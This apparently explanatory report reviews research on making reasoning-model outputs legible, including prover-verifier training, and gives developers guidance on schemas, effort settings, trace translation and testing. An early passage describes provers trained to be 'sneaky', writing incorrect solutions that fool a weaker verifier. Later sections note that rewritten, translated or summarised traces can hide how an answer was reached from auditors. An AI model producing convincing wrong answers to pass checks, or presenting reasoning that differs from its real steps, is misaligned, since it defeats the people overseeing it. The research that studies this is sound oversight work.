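Rules about capitals and commas are easy to test, but developers are more likely to care whether a person can follow the reasoning. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this at OpenAI, using grade-school maths, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They first trained a model only to get correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

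The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted or, when told to be "sneaky", for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. Those incorrect solutions became training data for the next verifier, so the same trick stopped working.

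After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as the original model's, and accuracy had risen substantially. But according to OpenAI, the accuracy gain was half that from training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60% for the helpful solutions and 80% with training for correctness alone.

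In this setup, the same text has to solve the problem and be easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the two tasks, and Kim and Lee tried it with Llama 2 7B. They trained one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer. The solver scored 57.0% and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained in the original way scored 22.3%.

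The 22.3% figure may overstate the loss in accuracy, since Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single model might have done better with room to reason before writing its proof. They also didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Like two-pass generation, the method preserves accuracy by leaving the original reasoning unchanged, so the argument the reader sees may differ from the steps that produced the answer.

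In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave much weaker models parts of 84,000 traces from 12 open models and checked whether the weaker models could finish the problems. More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked 11th for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception, ranking third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. The correlation doesn't show that making a given model's trace easier to follow would lower its accuracy.

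In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut a model's trace at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, had three other models continue from each point, and rewarded the first model when they reached its answer. Training with this reward lowered average accuracy on four reasoning tests by 3.2 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.2 for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Rewarding correctness at the same time worked poorly because the two rewards conflicted. Training on correct answers in a separate step, without changing the target for the trace, raised accuracy to 1.8 and 1.5 points above the original models.

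The models also had extra training on correct answers, so those gains don't show that making traces readable has no effect on accuracy. Models trained only for correctness scored 1.0 and 1.6 points higher still, which is a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost. Readability also improved only slightly. A judge model's average readability score for Qwen3-14B's traces rose from 93.2 to 94.1, compared with 91.1 after training for correctness alone, and Sivakumaran and colleagues didn't ask people to read the traces.

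## Choosing constraints when deploying a reasoning model

A developer who deploys a reasoning model should usually constrain only the visible output, not the trace. This can supply the JSON that software needs with little risk to accuracy. An effort setting is a better way to save money than a word limit, and translating a trace afterwards is usually safer than making the model reason in the reader's language. A lot depends on how each provider's software treats the trace. Providers change this often, so the statements about it below include dates.

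### What a schema covers

According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs* (as of 25 October 2026), the grammar built from a schema applies only to Claude's direct output. It doesn't apply to the trace, which Anthropic calls thinking, or to function calls, which have a separate "strict" mode.

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, works in much the same way. vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* describes an engine that looks for the token that ends the trace and skips structured output during the reasoning. The notes to an example program, vLLM's *OpenAI Chat Completion Structured Outputs With Reasoning*, confirm that the schema guides only the final output.

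The trace is probably unconstrained at OpenAI too, though this is less certain. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* applies the schema to "text responses", which the service returns separately from the reasoning. Developers can't read the trace to check, but the service reports how many reasoning tokens each reply used. If that number fell sharply when they added a schema, they would have reason to worry that the schema was constraining the trace.

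All dates in this table are from 2026:

| | Claude models | OpenAI models | Open models in vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a schema constrain the trace? | No (25 October) | Probably not (26 August) | No (4 June) |
| Can developers turn the trace off? | Not on Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2; on Haiku 5.5, only at high effort or below (25 November) | Not on GPT-6.2 Astra or Sol (22 November) | Yes, on models such as Qwen3 (4 June) |
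| What can users see of the trace? | A summary or nothing (25 November) | A summary, on request (22 November) | The full text (4 June) |

When the reasoning trace is off, the schema covers everything the model writes, so the accuracy losses from one-pass formats can return. Developers may run a model this way without meaning to. As of 25 November, the trace was off by default on Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. In vLLM, it was off by default for Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Newer Claude models have it on but can skip it on requests that look simple. An answer-only schema then leaves no room for any reasoning steps.

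Turning the trace off can also cause problems unrelated to arithmetic. Anthropic warns that, with the trace off, Haiku 5.5 may skip a function call it needs if the request also asks for JSON, and Opus 5 occasionally writes function calls as plain text. Teams using vLLM should check that the schema still takes effect without a trace, because the engine relies on the end-of-trace marker.

### Getting output that software can read

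The safest starting point is to turn on the model's reasoning trace and use a small schema with only the fields the software needs. In *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, Anthropic promises valid output "without any impact to model performance", but this is a seller's claim about its own product. It is plausible for a small schema after a full trace, but a team should test it on its own schema.

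A reasoning field before the answer is a good idea for models without a trace, but it can trigger refusals on recent Claude models. As of 24 November, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists a JSON field called "reasoning", "thinking" or "trace" among the common causes of a refusal. The service treats such a field as an attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning, and Anthropic charges for the refused request. Anthropic advises developers to ask for a short explanation instead. OpenAI's guide, by contrast, includes a maths-tutoring schema with a list of steps before the final answer, so a schema that works well with one provider may fail with another.

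Field order also matters. Anthropic keeps the schema's order, except that it puts required fields before optional ones. If a developer lists an optional "explanation" before a required "answer", the model will write the answer first. Making both fields required keeps the explanation first.

Forced function calls are riskier than schemas. On the Claude models that accept them, the reply starts with the call and has no reasoning trace, so a reasoning model has no protection against the kind of collapse Fan found when GPT-4o-mini had to answer through a function. Several of the newest Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, reject forced calls. Leaving the call optional avoids the problem, as long as the software can handle a reply without a call.

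If a model already writes valid JSON when asked, a developer may not need a mask. Ray tested this on the calendar task by using an ordinary program to read the prompted JSON and rewrite it in the required form. Accuracy stayed at 91.5% because the program didn't change any values. A team could do the same and make a second call only when the program can't read the output. This fixes the format but can't recover any accuracy lost by asking for JSON.

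### When a second pass pays for itself

Two-pass generation is most useful when the model's reasoning trace is turned off or the schema is too large to simplify. Whether it is worth the money depends on how serious a wrong answer would be.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose input costs 2 dollars per million tokens and output costs 10. The model writes 100 tokens a second, and each call adds half a second of delay. In one pass, the model reads 600 tokens, including the format instructions, and writes 400 tokens of JSON. In two passes, it first reads the 400-token question and writes a 500-token answer. It then reads the question, the answer and 200 tokens of format instructions, and writes 300 tokens of JSON.

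| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Delay | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constrained pass | 600 | 400 | 0.52 cents | 4.5 s | 84% |
| Two passes | 1,500 | 800 | 1.10 cents | 9.0 s | 89% |

The second pass costs 0.58 cents more per question and prevents 5 errors per 100 questions. It pays for itself when an error costs more than

$$\frac{1.10 - 0.52}{0.89 - 0.84} = 11.6 \text{ cents.}$$

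Preventing an error may not justify a second pass in a tool that sorts photos. The second pass would be worthwhile in a tool that processes invoices, because a single error could easily take someone ten minutes to fix.

If the developer values each second of waiting at a tenth of a cent, the 4.5 extra seconds add 0.45 cents and raise the break-even point to about 21 cents. Using a cheaper model for the conversion lowers the break-even point. If the second call costs a fifth as much, it is about 3 cents, excluding the value of waiting time.

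The result is very sensitive to the accuracy gain, which is also the hardest number to measure. If a test shows only that the gain is between 1 and 9 points, the break-even point could be from 6 to 58 cents. The 5 points assumed here are close to the average loss that Lee and colleagues recovered with two passes in models without a trace. In models with a trace, the format lowers accuracy only slightly, so a second pass has little to recover, though it may still help if the first call tends to run out of tokens.

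### Lower cost and shorter waits

Hiding the reasoning trace on Claude models makes the visible text start sooner, but Anthropic still bills for every token of the original reasoning, not the shorter summary. OpenAI also bills reasoning tokens as output. A rule that shortens only the visible output may therefore save very little money.

Lowering the effort setting is usually the better first step, although accuracy on hard problems can drop substantially. Prompting the model to reason less is less dependable. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* notes that a phrase meant to discourage thinking doesn't reliably reduce it on Haiku 5.5.

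A low token limit is a poor way to save money, because the reasoning trace and the visible output share it. If the trace uses it up, the developer pays for an empty reply. As of 22 November, OpenAI recommended that developers first trying its reasoning models reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output, then adjust that number to what their prompts use. The limit is better used to stop runaway replies than to shorten ordinary ones.

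Developers who run open models can also set a separate budget for the trace, which vLLM supported as of 4 June for models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek's. This is budget forcing, so it guarantees room for an answer, but the answer may still be poor. The developer can insert a sentence just before the trace ends, instructing the model to give its solution now.

### Reasoning that people can read

A French user or auditor may want to read the reasoning in French. The developer can make the model reason in French or translate the trace afterwards.

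Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a service answers 10,000 questions a day with traces of 4,000 tokens, and that reasoning in French lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points. Forcing the model to reason in French then produces 500 more wrong answers a day, no matter how few traces anyone reads. Translating a trace afterward into 4,500 tokens of French costs 5.3 cents at the prices above. That comes to 530 dollars a day for all the traces, but only 5.30 dollars for the 100 that an auditor reads. Each translation takes about 45 seconds, but users can have their answer in the meantime.

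Forcing the language of the reasoning makes more sense when accuracy barely changes, as it did for the largest models on general-knowledge questions, or when someone has to read nearly every trace. The constraint should then apply to every run, because an auditor who forces French only during an audit will not be reading the reasoning that produced users' answers.

A French auditor can use a translation to check whether the model used the right figures from the question, whether each step follows, and whether it considered a rule it should have applied. But the auditor can't tell whether the translator repaired a muddled step, dropped a "probably" or left out a failed attempt. This is a realistic worry, since the translating model may have condensed the traces in *ReasonXL*.

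Some of these errors are easy to catch. Software can compare the numbers, names and formulas in the two versions. Someone who reads both languages can check a small sample in full, which matters because the software comparison won't catch a missing "not". The team should keep the original text as the record.

A summary is quicker to read and takes fewer resources to produce, but it leaves out more. A summariser is likely to cut abandoned approaches and repeated doubts first, which may be what an auditor cares about most.

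Developers who use the large commercial services don't get this choice, because they never receive the raw trace. Anthropic, for example, has a different model summarize the reasoning and returns the full text only in encrypted form. A translation of that summary is a translation of another model's account. An auditor who needs the actual words needs a model whose traces the developer can store, such as an open model run in vLLM. Even a stored trace doesn't include the computation inside each forward pass.

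Most users need only a short explanation in the visible output, in their own language. This takes little extra compute, and models follow language instructions much more reliably there than in the chain of thought. The explanation lets users judge whether the answer is well supported, but it doesn't show how the model reached it.

### A test that a team can run

Published results can suggest which constraints to try, but they can't settle what a particular schema will do to a particular model. OpenAI itself advises developers to use their own tests to find the best structure. The following procedure should detect most of the problems described so far:

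1. **Collect questions near the model's limit.** Run the free-form prompt several times on real tasks and keep those the model gets right only some of the time. Then measure the baseline with new runs, since reusing the runs that selected the questions would bias the comparison. Add a random sample of ordinary traffic to show how much the constraint matters in practice.
2. **Write three prompts.** One is the short free-form prompt and one has the constraint. The third asks for the same content as the constrained prompt, in ordinary prose. The difference between the last two is the effect of the format.
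3. **Keep everything else the same.** Use the same questions, model version, effort setting and generous token limit. Alternate between the prompts so that a change in the provider's service affects all of them.
4. **Sort the outputs before scoring them.** Count refusals, truncated replies, unreadable replies, readable wrong answers and readable right answers separately. Record whether each reply had a trace and how many tokens it used.
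5. **Compare the results question by question.** Report how many questions the constraint lost and gained, and give an interval for the difference.
6. **Repeat the test whenever the model, schema or provider changes.** Keep the questions and the old outputs so that the new results have something to be compared with.

On Claude models, the second step can't fully separate the effect of the prompt from that of the mask, because Anthropic adds its own format instructions whenever a developer turns on structured outputs. The combined measurement is still enough for deciding whether to use the feature.

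The separate counts in the fourth step matter because a constraint can replace parse failures with wrong answers that parse correctly and are harder to detect. In Ray's larger experiment, the answer-only schema made every output valid, but the share of outputs that were valid and wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. A team that monitored only parse failures would have seen a big improvement. Retrying unreadable outputs can't help with these errors, because the software accepts them as valid.

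Providers' status codes make some of the sorting easy. Claude's replies include a stop reason that identifies refusals and truncation, and OpenAI marks truncated replies as incomplete. The scorer also has to allow for small deviations. As of 25 October, Anthropic didn't guarantee the capitalisation of fixed options, so a strict comparison could mark an answer wrong because "Conversation topic 3" came back as "Conversation Topic 3".

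McNemar's test works for one run per question. For the interval, a team can use the bootstrap, as Ray did. Software draws questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, to build a new set of the same size. It keeps each question's two results together and recalculates the difference. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. For the calendar task, Ray's interval for the 43.5-point loss ran from 36.0 to 51.0 points. If there are several runs per question, the team should average them first, because repeated runs of one question don't count as separate questions.

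Small tests will miss small losses. If *d* is the share of questions whose result changes and Δ is the true loss, a test has about an 80% chance of finding a significant difference when the number of questions is

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,d}{\Delta^2}.$$

In the unmasked tests by Lee and colleagues, roughly 26% of answers changed between free form and a required format. At that rate, a team needs about 200 questions to detect a 10-point drop in accuracy, 815 for a 5-point drop and 2,300 for a 3-point drop. Averaging several runs per question reduces the number of questions needed.

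### Agents and long documents

The experiments on format, language and style described so far mostly used single questions with short prompts, so they are a weak guide to agents that make dozens of function calls, where small effects can add up. If each of 30 calls must succeed on the first try, lowering the success rate per call from 99% to 98% cuts the chance of finishing from 74% to 55%. Real agents can often notice an error and try again, so the effect might be much smaller. A team should measure whether the agent completes whole tasks, rather than whether each call is valid.

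Strict function calling seems to make valid calls more likely. *Better Models Worse Tools*, a developer's report from July 2026, describes a session in which about 20% of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts failed. Removing earlier thinking from the history halved the failures, and strict mode eliminated them. This is only one session, and a valid call can still contain the wrong values. Anthropic also allows at most 20 strict functions per request, so agents with more functions have to leave some unenforced.

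If a developer switches thinking on or off between a function call and its result, Anthropic's service turns thinking off for that request without an error message, so the agent loses its trace. Logging which replies contain a trace would reveal this.

When an answer draws on a long document, readers often need to see which passages support it, but as of 25 October, requests that combined Anthropic's citation feature with JSON outputs returned an error. A developer could get a cited answer in prose and convert it to JSON in a second call, or add a quotation field to the JSON and have software check that each quotation appears in the document. Long inputs also leave less room for the trace and the answer, so truncation deserves particular attention in these tests.
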